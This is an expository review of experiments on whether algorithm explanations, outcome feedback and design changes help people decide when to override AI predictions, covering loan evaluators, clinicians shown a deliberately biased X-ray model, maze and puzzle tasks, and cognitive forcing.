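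In an online experiment with 20 products, Balakrishnan and colleagues found the predicted bias towards averaging, and estimated that it increased people's prediction errors by 20% to 61%. In a second experiment, they told people which features the algorithm used but not how it combined them, which reduced prediction error by 25%. In a third, they encouraged people to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm based only on their private information, which reduced error by 34%.

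The list of features probably helps because people can see from it what the algorithm is missing. An allocator can check the list for promotions and add their effect only if the forecast doesn't already include it. The investors who double-counted borrowers' competitiveness also had a list of features, but theirs included the size of each effect, which may have tempted them to weigh the features again themselves.

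This is good evidence that a modest explanation can improve overrides, since following the algorithm more often could not have helped where people's private information was valuable. It also suggests a different interpretation of the Tapestry result. The allocators could see that the readable algorithm left out promotions and holidays, so they could make the right sort of correction. If they still made things worse, they may have corrected for things they did not really know, or corrected by too much.

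People tend to overrate their own information. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher on an experiment in AI-assisted fact-checking said that people may underuse an AI because they act as if their own information is more accurate than it is, or as if the AI is less accurate than it is. Overconfidence in their own information explained most of the departure from ideal use. Explaining how the AI works would not obviously correct this, because people are misjudging their own information rather than the AI.

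### Showing people how the predictions turned out

Another way to inform people about an algorithm is to tell them, after each prediction, what really happened. *Will We Trust What We Don't Understand?* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2021) compared this outcome feedback with explanations. In two online experiments, 800 and 711 people estimated how likely speed-dating couples were to want a second date. They judged 12 couples on their own, then judged the same couples again with an AI's predictions.

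Some participants saw a SHAP chart of which features most affected the AI's predictions overall. Others saw a LIME chart for the particular couple, and the rest saw no explanation. Half of each group also learned after each couple whether the two had wanted another date. The table gives the effect of each on weight of advice, in standard deviations, using the midpoints of the reported confidence intervals.

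| Shown to participants | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome feedback | +0.30 | +0.27 |
| SHAP chart for the AI overall | +0.15 | +0.09 |
| LIME chart for this couple | +0.13 | +0.14 |

Feedback moved people towards the AI two to three times as much as explanations did, though the intervals overlap. Of the four estimates for explanations, only the SHAP estimate from the first experiment was statistically significant, and that result depended on how the researchers treated cases where people already nearly agreed with the AI. Combining explanations and feedback had no detectable effect beyond the sum of their separate effects.

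Unlike the readable algorithms at Tapestry and in the demand forecasts, the explanations did not make people rely less on the AI. This may be because a bar chart of influences is harder to troubleshoot than a one-sentence rule, or because people had no strong expectations about how an AI should judge a date.

The AI was more accurate than the participants on average, so following it more should have improved their predictions. Yet both feedback and explanations had only modest effects on accuracy. People can learn from feedback how often an algorithm is right, which helps them decide how much to rely on it in general but does little to help them judge whether the next prediction is wrong. Feedback can also mislead people, as it apparently did in Green and Chen's pretrial experiment.

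Feedback may still keep people from judging an algorithm by its appearance. Participants in the demand-forecasting experiment did not see actual demand until the end, so those who thought an average was too simple could not learn how well it worked. Participants in the apartment experiment saw ten real prices before the test began. They already had better evidence of the model's quality, which may be one reason why seeing its weights did not change how closely they followed it on ordinary apartments.

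The fashion retailer Zara tried giving feedback to the managers who set its clearance prices. IESE's *How to get managers to heed algorithm-based recommendations* (2023) describes research by Anna Saez de Tejada Cuenca and Felipe Caro on seven clearance sales. In a pilot, managers who followed an algorithm's price recommendations increased clearance revenue by almost 6%. After Zara introduced the algorithm everywhere, managers began to override it, sometimes more than half the time, usually by cutting prices sooner or further than it recommended. Those who overrode it more often earned less revenue. This alone does not prove the overrides were bad, since managers with slow sales had more reason to cut prices.

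Saez de Tejada Cuenca and Caro trace many of the overrides to a difference in goals. Managers were used to weekly reports on how much stock remained, and tried to clear it quickly. The algorithm was designed to maximize revenue over the whole sale, which could mean keeping prices high at first. Zara then gave managers easier-to-interpret feedback on the revenue they had earned, and they followed the algorithm more. The increase was largest among those who had overridden it most. IESE does not report whether the remaining overrides were better than before.

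## When the explanation itself shows that the prediction is wrong

People can learn from feedback on past results how reliable an algorithm is in general. To catch a mistake in a particular case, they need evidence about that case, which the explanation sometimes provides.

Suppose a lender's algorithm recommends refusing a loan and lists its reasons. The reasons may contradict each other, as when the applicant's three repaid loans count in his favour but his long history of borrowing counts heavily against him. A reason may not fit the case, such as "no regular income" for someone whose payslips are in the file. Or it may have nothing to do with repayment, such as the typeface of the application. Anyone who reads the list can see the contradiction. But an evaluator needs the payslips and time to look at them to object to the point about income, and she needs to know what makes people repay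 to dismiss the typeface.

People don't always use an explanation's evidence that a prediction is wrong. Loan evaluators apparently used contradictory reasons to correct errors made by an accurate algorithm, but hospital clinicians followed a biased model even when its explanations showed that it relied on irrelevant parts of an X-ray.

### Loan evaluators and an accurate algorithm

*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Lu and Zhang, 2025) reports a field experiment in which evaluators and an algorithm assessed loan applications together. The researchers varied whether evaluators had a little or a lot of information about the applicant, and whether they saw the algorithm's reasons. In *To Rehumanize A Dehumanized Process*, an overview of his own research, Tian Lu explains that evaluators first decided alone, then made a final decision after receiving the algorithm's recommendation.

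The final decisions were better than those of either the evaluators or the algorithm alone. According to the journal editors' *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, this was true in all four versions of the task. The result is unusual, since Vaccaro and colleagues found that combinations of people and AI do worse on average than the better of the two alone.

Lu described where the gains came from in a 2026 interview, ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm*. The algorithm was already highly accurate, so following it was usually sensible, and evaluators improved on it by correcting a fairly small number of mistakes. They wrongly rejected fewer qualified borrowers without approving significantly more people who later defaulted. Lu gave no figures for either change. (Lenders normally never learn whether someone they turned away would have repaid, so any count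 of wrongful rejections depends on how researchers obtained those outcomes.)

Asked in the ASU News interview how the researchers had encouraged disagreement, Lu said they had varied whether evaluators could see the algorithm's reasons. The results therefore do not show that telling staff to be sceptical would work, although ASU News's introduction attributes the better decisions to encouraging loan officers to evaluate recommendations critically.

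### Reasons that contradict each other

The evaluators' best overrides came when they noticed what the researchers call algorithm self-contradiction. Lu describes this informally as the algorithm highlighting factors that appear inconsistent with one another. He also mentions signals that did not seem consistent with the applicant's case, which is a different problem. A computer could search a list of reasons for contradictions, but only someone who knows the applicant's circumstances can tell that a reason does not fit them.

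Most loan applicants have strengths and weaknesses, so a full feature attribution will show reasons for and against approval, and these don't strictly contradict each other. But when the reasons on both sides are strong, the prediction may be fragile. In the invented example below, the algorithm adds up the reasons for and against each applicant and approves anyone with a positive total. Suppose each number is typically off by about 10%.

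| | Reasons for | Reasons against | Total | Chance that the total should be negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant A | +0.2 | −0.1 | +0.1 | Almost none |
| Applicant B | +2.0 | −1.9 | +0.1 | About 36% |

The two applicants have the same score, so an evaluator who sees only the score has no basis for treating them differently. If she also sees the explanation, she can tell that B's approval depends on two large contributions that nearly cancel out, and that a small error in either could reverse it. The example assumes that larger contributions have larger errors, which may not be true of a real model.

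An explanation can reveal such a conflict only if it shows the features that lowered the predicted risk as well as those that raised it. In the job-centre experiment by Wan and colleagues, counsellors could not have seen a conflict behind a "high" rating, because their screens listed only features that had raised the risk.

Contradictory reasons may also be a sign that a case is hard. An applicant with a good salary and large debts is difficult for anybody to judge, and an evaluator might notice this from the application without any explanation. But Lu reports that evaluators who saw the algorithm's reasons made barely more overrides than those who did not, and that their overrides were more selective and more effective. If evaluators had spotted all the hard cases from the applications alone, seeing the reasons should have made little difference.

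### Why most disagreement did not help

*The Power of Disagreement* has three main findings about overrides, which the researchers call disagreement:

- Overrides had a large but non-linear effect on how much evaluators improved on the algorithm.
- Differences between how evaluators and the algorithm made decisions led to more overrides but no improvement.
- Self-contradiction led to more overrides and helped evaluators choose the right ones.

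When an algorithm is highly accurate, the effect of overrides on decision quality is almost inevitably somewhat non-linear. If an evaluator starts with the most suspicious recommendations, her first few overrides will probably help, but later ones will increasingly replace right decisions with wrong ones. Lu says that excessive disagreement made decisions worse.

A lender also has to consider money. Suppose it earns $10 on a loan that the borrower repays and loses $50 on one that defaults. Approving someone the algorithm rejected is then worthwhile only if the chance of repayment is above five in six. Rejecting someone the algorithm approved is worthwhile if the chance of default is above one in six, so an evaluator could be right to reject an applicant who will probably repay.

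To illustrate the other two findings, suppose an algorithm is right about 900 of 1,000 applications. An evaluator's first judgement differs from 60% of its wrong recommendations and 20% of its right ones. The reasons look contradictory for 50% of the wrong recommendations and 10% of the right ones, whatever the evaluator first thought.

| When she overrides | Productive overrides | Harmful overrides | Right decisions |
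|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Whenever she initially disagrees | 60 | 180 | 780 |
| Whenever the reasons look contradictory | 50 | 90 | 860 |
| Only when both are true | 30 | 18 | 912 |

Her own judgement and a contradiction together justify overriding such an accurate algorithm, but neither is enough alone. Even with both, the benefit is only 12 decisions in 1,000. This fits Lu's description of evaluators who overrode the algorithm when its recommendation conflicted with their own judgement, especially when its reasons also looked inconsistent.

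An evaluator who thinks less like the algorithm might initially disagree with 70% of its wrong recommendations and 30% of its right ones. Using the same rule, she would make 62 overrides instead of 48, but the net gain would be 8 right decisions instead of 12, because most of the additional overrides would be of recommendations that were right.

A bank that wants better overrides would therefore need people who disagree with its algorithm where it is wrong, not just people who think differently from it. They might, for example, know something the algorithm does not. In *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found in data from a small-business lender that loan officers added more to profits, beyond the AI's recommendations, when they collected and used more "soft" information. Soft information is usually hard to put into a database, such as an impression of how well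 the owner runs the business.

### Much information and visible reasons together

The value of seeing the algorithm's reasons seems to depend on what else the evaluator knows. In his overview, Lu reports that showing evaluators the reasons reduced the benefit of working with the algorithm when they had little information about the applicant, and increased it when they had a lot. The published abstract says only that the benefit varied across the four versions.

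Lu and Zhang (2025) found a similar result in *1 + 1 > 2?*, a two-stage field experiment with a large Asian microloan company. They varied how much information evaluators had, whether people and the algorithm worked together, and whether evaluators saw the algorithm's explanations. Evaluators needed both extensive information and explanations to improve on the algorithm. When they had both, their involvement significantly reduced the default rate compared with the algorithm's decisions alone.

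Lu and Zhang based the experiment on dual-process theories, which distinguish quick, intuitive thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. They conclude that the combination prompted evaluators to actively rethink their decisions. Evaluators connected features they had just noticed with others they had overlooked in the file, some of which could correct the algorithm's mistakes.

For example, an explanation might list "moved house twice this year" as a reason for refusing a loan. Without the rest of the file, an evaluator can only accept the reason or reject it. With the file, she may notice that the applicant has also been promoted twice by a company with several offices, which makes the moves look less worrying. She might never have put the two facts together if the explanation had not drawn her attention to the moves. (This applicant is invented.)

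The rethinking also reduced gender gaps. Such gaps can favour women. In another study of microloans, described in Lu's overview, he and his colleagues found that evaluators favoured female applicants, partly from preference and partly because of their beliefs about who would repay. Lu and Zhang report that accuracy improved too, which a smaller gap does not ensure by itself.

### Whether the lending papers agree, and whether they are independent

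The two papers seem to conflict, possibly because they emphasise different outcomes. The journal editors report that evaluators and the algorithm together outperformed the algorithm alone in all four versions of the task, whereas Lu and Zhang found an improvement only with both extensive information and explanations. *The Power of Disagreement* counts correct approvals and correct rejections, while the main result in *1 + 1 > 2?* is the default rate, the share of approved loans that borrowers fail to repay.

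Suppose an algorithm approves 600 of 1,000 applicants and 60 of them default. The table shows what two invented groups of evaluators might do with its recommendations.

| | Loans | Defaults | Default rate | Change in right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm alone | 600 | 60 | 10% | – |
| Evaluators who approve 50 more people, of whom 45 repay | 650 | 65 | 10% | +40 |
| Evaluators who reject 100 more people, of whom 80 would have repaid | 500 | 40 | 8% | −60 |

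The evaluators who approve more people make better decisions without changing the default rate. Those who reject more people lower the default rate but turn away four good borrowers for every bad one. A lower default rate is therefore weak evidence of better judgement if approvals also fall. Lu states that the gains did not come from a general change in approval standards, which suggests that evaluators in *The Power of Disagreement* did not simply become stricter.

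The papers may also share an experiment. Lu and Zhang co-wrote both, the same Chinese research grant supported both, and both vary the amount of information and whether the reasons are visible. The abstracts don't make clear whether the experiment is the same, so it is safer to treat the papers as two analyses of one line of work than as independent confirmation that contradictory explanations help people override an algorithm.

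### Hospital clinicians and a biased model

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023) tested whether explanations reduce the harm from a model's errors, as recent regulatory guidance had assumed. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues used explanations of a model that they had deliberately made unreliable.

The participants were 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. In an online survey, they read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-rays. For each patient, they judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease) was a cause.

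Each clinician assessed two patients without AI and six with it. A standard model made three of the six predictions, and a systematically biased model made the other three. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see an explanation, in the form of a heatmap of the X-ray, with each of the six predictions, and 231 to see only the predictions.

One of the biased models rated pneumonia as likely because of the patient's age, according to Michigan Medicine's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. The University of Michigan's version of the announcement adds that heatmaps highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. Low bone density is a sign of age rather than pneumonia. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the researchers meant the flaws to be obvious, with the model focusing entirely on parts of the X-ray unrelated to the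 illness.

Without AI, clinicians were 73.0% accurate. The table shows how far the predictions moved them from that figure.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap | Added by the heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 points | +4.4 points | +1.5 points |
| Biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points | +2.3 points |

(The last figure differs slightly from the other two in its row because of rounding.)

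The heatmaps recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model, but this improvement was not statistically significant. Its 95% confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 percentage points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps could therefore have undone nearly two-thirds of the original loss or none of it, though a full recovery is unlikely.

Clinicians only needed to recognise from the heatmap that the biased predictions were worthless. If they had then ignored those predictions, their accuracy should have returned to about 73%. MDedge reports that the loss of accuracy came mainly from lower specificity, meaning that clinicians more often diagnosed conditions the patients did not have. For instance, a clinician who would have ruled out pneumonia in an elderly patient might have changed her mind after seeing the model's high score.

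The biased model's heatmaps did little to protect people from its wrong predictions, but unlike the written rationales that Khanna and colleagues showed to medical students, they do not seem to have made those predictions more persuasive.

More recent work on medical images also gives little support to heatmaps. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were 82.5% accurate without AI, 87.7% with its predictions and 88.5% when they also saw heatmaps. The last increase was not significant, and some of it may have come from looking at the scans again, since the surgeons always saw the heatmaps last. The study tested whether heatmaps help people who already have an ordinary model's predictions, not whether they help people notice that a model is faulty. The review rated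 only eight of its studies, about 16%, as having a low risk of bias.

### Why the evaluators succeeded and the clinicians did not

The lending and hospital studies differ in too many ways for a comparison to identify the cause. Only one of the likely causes, the amount of other information, was varied at random in either line of research.

| Difference | Lending | Hospital | Evidence that it matters |
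|---|---|---|---|
| Other information | Little or much | Detailed patient descriptions | Tested in lending |
| Form of the explanation | Factors behind the recommendation | Coloured areas of an X-ray | Conjecture |
| Expertise | Loan evaluators | Hospital clinicians, mostly young | Conjecture |
| Setting and incentives | Field experiment with loan applications | Online survey about written cases | Conjecture, with some evidence from other lenders |

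The lending experiments suggest that people need other information to make use of an explanation, but having that information may not be enough. The clinicians had a great deal of it, including laboratory results and the X-ray itself, and explanations still did little for them.

The form of the explanation is a more plausible reason for the difference. Loan evaluators work with facts such as income and debts every day, so they can check a list of reasons directly against the application. A heatmap shows which area of the image affected the prediction, but not which feature in that area mattered. A clinician who sees colour over the ribs has to infer that the model is using bone density as a proxy for age and basing its pneumonia score on age. She might instead assume that the colour has spilled over from the lung. The hospital study did not test a written explanation of the same flaw, so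 its results cannot show whether a clearer explanation would have worked.

The two flaws also require different knowledge to detect. An evaluator can notice that two reasons conflict even if she knows nothing about how the model works. A heatmap that consistently points to the bones contains no contradiction, so a clinician has to know that bones are irrelevant to pneumonia, which she does, and also that a model can be accurate in testing while relying on something irrelevant. Healthcare Dive reports that Jabbour and colleagues suggested limited knowledge of AI as one reason clinicians missed the bias.

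Medical expertise did not keep the clinicians from being misled, but they may have lacked the relevant kind. The Hospitalist notes that the study focused on clinicians who make treatment decisions, and that others might understand the explanations better. Radiologists, for example, routinely decide which parts of an image matter. The participants were also younger than average for their professions. The researchers did not compare heatmaps across groups chosen for different levels of expertise, so we don't know whether more experience would have helped.

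Incentives may matter as well. A clinician who misjudges a patient in a web survey harms nobody, so she may study a heatmap less closely than she would at work, although a real ward has more interruptions. Chen, Cheng and colleagues found that loan officers contributed less when they were mentally tired or averse to algorithms, and when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Soft information became more valuable when the lender judged officers on both how many loans they approved and how well those loans performed. These patterns come from one company's records rather than an experiment on explanations, but they suggest that officers also need a reason to act on the mistakes they find.

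According to Lu's overview, he and several colleagues tested one such change by giving microloan evaluators a message that presented them as the main authority in the decision. These evaluators processed information more deeply, used the AI's recommendations more selectively and felt more responsible, with no loss of decision quality. These results are encouraging, but they are not evidence that the evaluators caught more mistakes.

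A hospital could test whether the form of the explanation matters by showing clinicians the same patients and biased predictions, and randomly assigning them to see a heatmap, a sentence such as "this score is high mainly because the bones look thin, which usually indicates age", or both. Comparing the clinicians with another group of professionals can't isolate this effect, because the groups differ in other ways too. If the sentence restored accuracy and the heatmap did not, the form of the explanation would be the likely problem. If neither worked, the clinicians would need something other than a clearer reason, such as more time to examine the case or a warning that the model might be biased.

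A lender could use software to detect some contradictions before anyone reads the explanation. The software could mark applications with strong reasons on both sides and ask an evaluator to spend longer on them. A message about an unusual apartment helped people in a similar way in the pricing experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues. The evaluator would still have to work out whether the recommendation was wrong, and the mark would be more useful the more of the conflict she could resolve from the file. This check would not protect a hospital from the biased pneumonia model, because the model's reasons were consistent from one elderly patient to the next.

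## Whether the reader can check what the explanation says

A loan evaluator who notices that an algorithm's reasons contradict each other still has to find out whether its recommendation is wrong. Some explanations let the reader check the recommendation directly. If an algorithm picks one of four exits from a maze and draws its route, anyone can trace the route and see whether it passes through a wall.

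*In Search of Verifiability*, by Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, argues that explanations help people and algorithms do better together than either does alone only to the extent that people can use them to check whether the prediction is correct. Most explanations instead describe how a model reached its prediction. Such a description can be clear and accurate and still leave the reader unable to tell whether the prediction is right.

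### Hard to find, easy to check

Fok and Weld compare a useful explanation to a certificate in computer science, which is evidence that makes the answer to a hard problem quick to check. Finding a way to colour a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring regions match can take a very long search, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once. If the algorithm searches and the person checks, they can do better together than either would alone, even if the algorithm is less accurate than the person.

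Checking an explanation may confirm a prediction but not refute it. If the algorithm's route through a maze crosses a wall, its reason is bad, but another route might still lead to the same exit.

On this view, an explanation doesn't have to describe how the model works. A route through a maze is useful even if the model found the exit in some other way. A written rationale unrelated to the computation behind a prediction could also be useful, if the reader can check its claims against the case.

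Feature attributions usually don't let the reader verify the prediction. A counsellor can confirm that a candidate is over 56, but she still won't know whether the candidate will find work within a year, and no explanation could prove it to her. Fok and Weld argue that, at best, the reader notices an obvious mismatch between what the model relied on and what it should have relied on, and disregards the prediction. The loan evaluators who spotted contradictory reasons did something similar.

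Fok and Weld support their argument with a list of 29 tasks from earlier studies. In five of them, explanations let people verify the prediction, and in all five, people working with the AI did better than either people or the AI alone. The same was true in three of the other 24 tasks, but in those three it was also true when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence, without explanations. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. Most of the five tasks also involved answering questions, which differs in many ways from predicting crime or income.

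### What checking costs

People who can check a prediction may not bother. In most of the tasks researchers have used, reading and judging the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task unaided. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) suggest in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that this is why explanations so often fail to reduce overreliance. They argue that people weigh, not always consciously, the effort of engaging with a task against the benefit, and follow the AI when the effort is too great.

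One way to write the condition is to let p be the chance that the prediction is wrong, V the value to the person of a right answer instead of a wrong one, c the effort of checking, and s the effort of finding the right answer after rejecting the prediction. If a check always exposes an error, it is worth making when

$$pV>c+ps$$

Suppose someone earns 50 cents for each maze she gets right, the AI is wrong about one maze in five, and she values her time at 20 cents a minute. Correcting the AI's errors would earn her an extra 10 cents per maze on average. The times in this example are invented.

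| What she sees | Effort per maze | Worth 10 cents? |
|---|---|---|
| Only the AI's answer, so she must solve the maze (60 seconds) | 20 cents | No |
| The route drawn on the maze (15 seconds to check) | 5 + 0.2 × 20 = 9 cents | Yes |
| The route as a list of directions (30 seconds to check) | 10 + 0.2 × 20 = 14 cents | No |

None of these checks would be worth making at one cent per maze. They also wouldn't be worth making if the AI were wrong only once in 20 mazes, because the benefit would fall to 2.5 cents, while checking a drawn route would still cost 6 cents. People have less reason to check an algorithm when it is more accurate, so some overreliance on a good algorithm may be a sensible use of time.

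A counsellor's decision not to check an assessment may not be sensible for everyone affected, because checking takes her own time while most of the benefit goes to the candidate. An employer who wants her to check therefore has to make checking easier or give her a reason to do it.

### Five experiments with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account on 731 people, who had to say which of four exits a maze led to. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, about as often as people working alone in pilot tests. When it was wrong, the route in its explanation went through a wall.

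| What varied | People compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, and whether people saw a drawn route | 340 | The route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but not on small or medium ones |
| Drawn route or written directions | 340 | Overreliance was higher with written directions, which were no better than no explanation |
| How obvious the fault was | 286 | Nobody followed a wrong answer when the route turned blue after crossing a wall |
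| Payment of 1 cent or 50 cents per correct maze | 114 | Overreliance was lower with the higher payment |
| Pay that people would give up for an explanation | 76 | People gave up more on harder mazes, and more for drawn routes than for written ones |

(Some people appear in more than one comparison.)

The results mostly fit the account. The drawn route and the written directions contained the same information, but only the drawn route helped, presumably because following "left, up, right" across a grid is tedious. In the payment experiment, the drawn route also reduced overreliance more than the higher payment did.

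The researchers had expected the route to help on medium mazes too, but it didn't, and they suggest that these mazes were not hard enough. That may be true, but the account becomes difficult to disprove if any failure can be explained by saying that the task was too easy or the explanation too hard. The same researchers explain the disappointing results of Bansal and colleagues both ways, suggesting that the reviews were too easy and the arguments about law-test questions too complicated. To test the account properly, researchers would have to measure how much effort each task takes before they knew whether explanations helped.

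The figure of zero overreliance comes from 15 people who each saw three wrong answers, so the true rate could be several per cent. It shows, unsurprisingly, that people will reject an answer when they can plainly see that it is wrong.

The researchers did not test for underreliance, but on the largest mazes the route also raised overall accuracy, so people there were not simply rejecting more answers, right and wrong alike. However, people had practised with feedback, and the explanations were unusually good. Every right answer came with a valid route and every wrong one with a visible fault. Few explanations of a credit score or a diagnosis could be as good.

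### Visual puzzles and law-test questions

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, by Cohen, Feng, Bloch and Kraus, describes experiments on two tasks that fall somewhere between mazes and credit scores in how easily a reader can check an explanation. In the first task, people chose the missing panel in a grid of shapes from eight options. In the second, they answered logic questions from the American law-school admission test.

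In the experiment where explanations made people more confident but no more accurate, the puzzles were hard, and the 27 students were right only 37.0% of the time before they saw any advice. Seeing the AI's answer alone hardly changed their confidence, from 3.66 to 3.61 out of 5, but seeing the reasons raised it to 3.81.

A second puzzle experiment had 100 students in five groups of 20. Each student solved ten puzzles, chosen so that the AI answered six of them correctly. Students without AI were right 24.6% of the time, while the four groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. No kind of explanation made students significantly more accurate than seeing the AI's answer alone.

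Students who saw written rationales followed 84.2% of the AI's right answers but corrected only 16.2% of its wrong ones. Those who saw the probability the model gave to each option followed 75.8% and corrected 37.5%. Each group saw 80 wrong answers, so these rates amount to 13 and 30 corrections. A test across all four groups with AI found no significant difference (p = 0.055). The rationales and the probabilities also came from different models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a specialised puzzle solver, so one group may have faced mistakes that were easier to spot.

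The researchers also calculated that accuracy would have been 69.5% instead of 60.5% under a simple rule that accepts the model's answer when its first choice is well ahead of its second and otherwise keeps the student's. The rule would have corrected fewer errors than the students did (31.2%), and accuracy would have risen only because it accepted far more of the model's right answers. Cohen and colleagues treat the result as a benchmark because the calculation reuses the same students' responses.

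Rationales did much better on the law-test questions. Another 80 students, again in groups of 20, answered ten questions each, and the advice they received was right on six.

| Shown with the AI's answer | Followed right answers | Corrected wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62.5% | 27.5% | 48.5% |
| Probabilities | 55.0% | 35.0% | 47.0% |
| Argument by a human expert | 68.3% | 36.2% | 55.5% |
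| Rationale by ChatGPT-5 | 89.2% | 47.5% | 72.5% |

The rationales made students more willing to follow the AI's right answers and better at correcting its wrong ones. Students who read them were more accurate than the AI, which was right 60% of the time. They also scored 24 points higher than the first group. By the accuracy formula, about two-thirds of that difference came from following right answers and the rest from correcting wrong ones.

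This is one of the literature's best results for explanations, and ease of checking could account for it. Everything needed to answer a law-test question is in the passage, so a student can compare each step of a rationale with the text. To check a rationale about shapes, she has to turn the words back into a picture and look for the rule herself, which is nearly the whole task. Cohen and colleagues suggest a similar reason for the result, but note that the two experiments also used different models and different explanations.

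The result fits less well with Fok and Weld's list, which includes written arguments about law-test questions among the explanations that do not let people verify the answer. Either ChatGPT-5's rationales were easier to check than those in the earlier study, or rationales can help people find errors without letting them verify the answer.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The recovery rate depends on only four questions per student. No group worked without AI, so we don't know how many of the corrections students would have made anyway. The paper also reports identical test statistics for recovery and accuracy. One of the two is probably a copying error, so the strength of the evidence on recovery is unclear.

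The AI was right only 60% of the time because the researchers selected the questions. If students who read rationales behaved the same way with a better model, they would beat it only while its accuracy was below about 81%:

$$\frac{0.475}{0.475+(1-0.892)}\approx 0.81$$

Above that level, they would reject right answers more often than they corrected wrong ones. GPT-4o's rationales, by contrast, made the medical students who read them correct fewer errors. The students may have been unable to check a claim about a drug using only what was on the screen, although no experiment has compared the two tasks directly.

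### The same reasons as text, a chart or highlights

The format of an explanation can change people's minds without making the prediction easier to check. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025) asked 283 people to predict whether university students would complete their studies or drop out. People gave a first answer, saw the AI's, and answered again. The AI was right in 11 of the 15 cases. Some people saw no explanation, and others saw which facts had mattered to the AI's prediction, shown as coloured highlights in the data table, a bar chart or a paragraph of text.

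When the AI disagreed with their first answer, people switched to its answer 42.9% of the time. Text explanations multiplied the odds of switching by about 6.5 and charts by about 4.9, compared with no explanation, while highlights had no significant effect. For people with AI experience, text multiplied the odds by less than two.

| | Switched when the AI was right | Switched when the AI was wrong |
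|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 48% | 34% |
| Text, no experience with AI | 76.7% | 73.3% |
| Text, experience with AI | 51.1% | 36.9% |
| Chart, experience with AI | 53.0% | 59.0% |

People without AI experience who read the text switched almost as readily to wrong answers as to right ones. They rejected only about 23% of right answers, compared with 52% for all participants, so they underrelied less, but their overreliance was very high. Experienced readers of the text were better than inexperienced ones at telling right answers from wrong ones, but no better than participants overall. Spillner and colleagues looked for these patterns after collecting the data and did not test the differences between subgroups. They also tested text and charts in a later round with a different AI, so some of the difference from the other groups may be due to the AI rather than the format.

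The study also suggests that people read little of the explanations. The researchers hid an instruction in one explanation, telling people to choose the answer the AI had not suggested. Of the participants who had passed an ordinary attention test, 87% missed it. The AI always agreed with the person's first answer in these cases, so people had little reason to read on. In general, people spent about half as long on their second answer when the AI agreed with them. Text explanations took them about four times as long as no explanation, charts three times and highlights twice.

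This is roughly what the cost-benefit account predicts, and it suggests that explanations are less likely to reveal errors that the person has also made. A counsellor who expected "high" and sees "high" has the least reason to read the list that would show her that the age is wrong.

### Making people think before they see the advice

If people don't check an AI's suggestion because following it is easier, designers can make it harder to accept without thinking. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions of "cognitive forcing", an idea from medicine, where checklists and compulsory pauses are meant to interrupt snap judgements. In the first, people had to answer before seeing the AI's suggestion and explanation. In the second, they had to wait 30 seconds to see them, and in the third, they saw them only if they clicked a button.

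The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. The simulated AI misidentified that ingredient in a quarter of cases. The table covers the choice of ingredient and pools the three forcing designs, which did not differ significantly from one another.

| | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
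|---|---|---|---|
| Right when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right overall | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these cases than those who had never seen the AI. On a stricter measure, which counted both the ingredient and its replacement, overreliance fell only from 30% to 26%, which was not a statistically significant drop.

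Overall accuracy hardly changed, so people must have become less accurate when the AI was right. The figures imply that their accuracy on those cases fell from about 72% to 67%.

Everyone who received AI advice in this experiment could also see an explanation, so the experiment doesn't show whether people used the explanation to find errors or just thought harder about the meal. Some of those who had to click to see the AI's suggestion may never have looked at it, which would reduce overreliance without any checking.

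People found the forcing designs more complex, rating them 2.95 out of 5 compared with 2.64 for explanations shown at once. They also trusted and liked them slightly less, though the differences were not significant. Participants who liked and trusted the system more did worse when the AI was wrong, so an organisation that chose a design by asking users would tend to choose badly. Buçinca and colleagues found that people who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others on the stricter measure, but both groups improved by similar amounts at finding the right ingredient.

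### Arguing for the other answer

A reader who sees only reasons in favour of a prediction has to come up with the objections herself. Reingold, Shen and Talati (2023), in *Dissenting Explanations*, gave people the objections. They trained a second model on the same hotel reviews that Lai and Tan had used, and picked 20 reviews on which it disagreed with the first. Each of the 178 participants judged all 20 as genuine or fake. All participants saw the first model's answer, which was wrong for eight of the reviews. One group also saw the words that led to that answer, and another saw those words, the second model's opposite answer, and the words that led to it.

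People who saw a separate model's opposing argument alongside the first model's followed the first model's wrong answers significantly less often than people who saw only the first model's argument. They also did so less often than people who saw the first model's evidence for and against its answer, so extra information alone doesn't seem to explain the effect. Disagreement from a separate model may be a clearer sign that the answer is in doubt.

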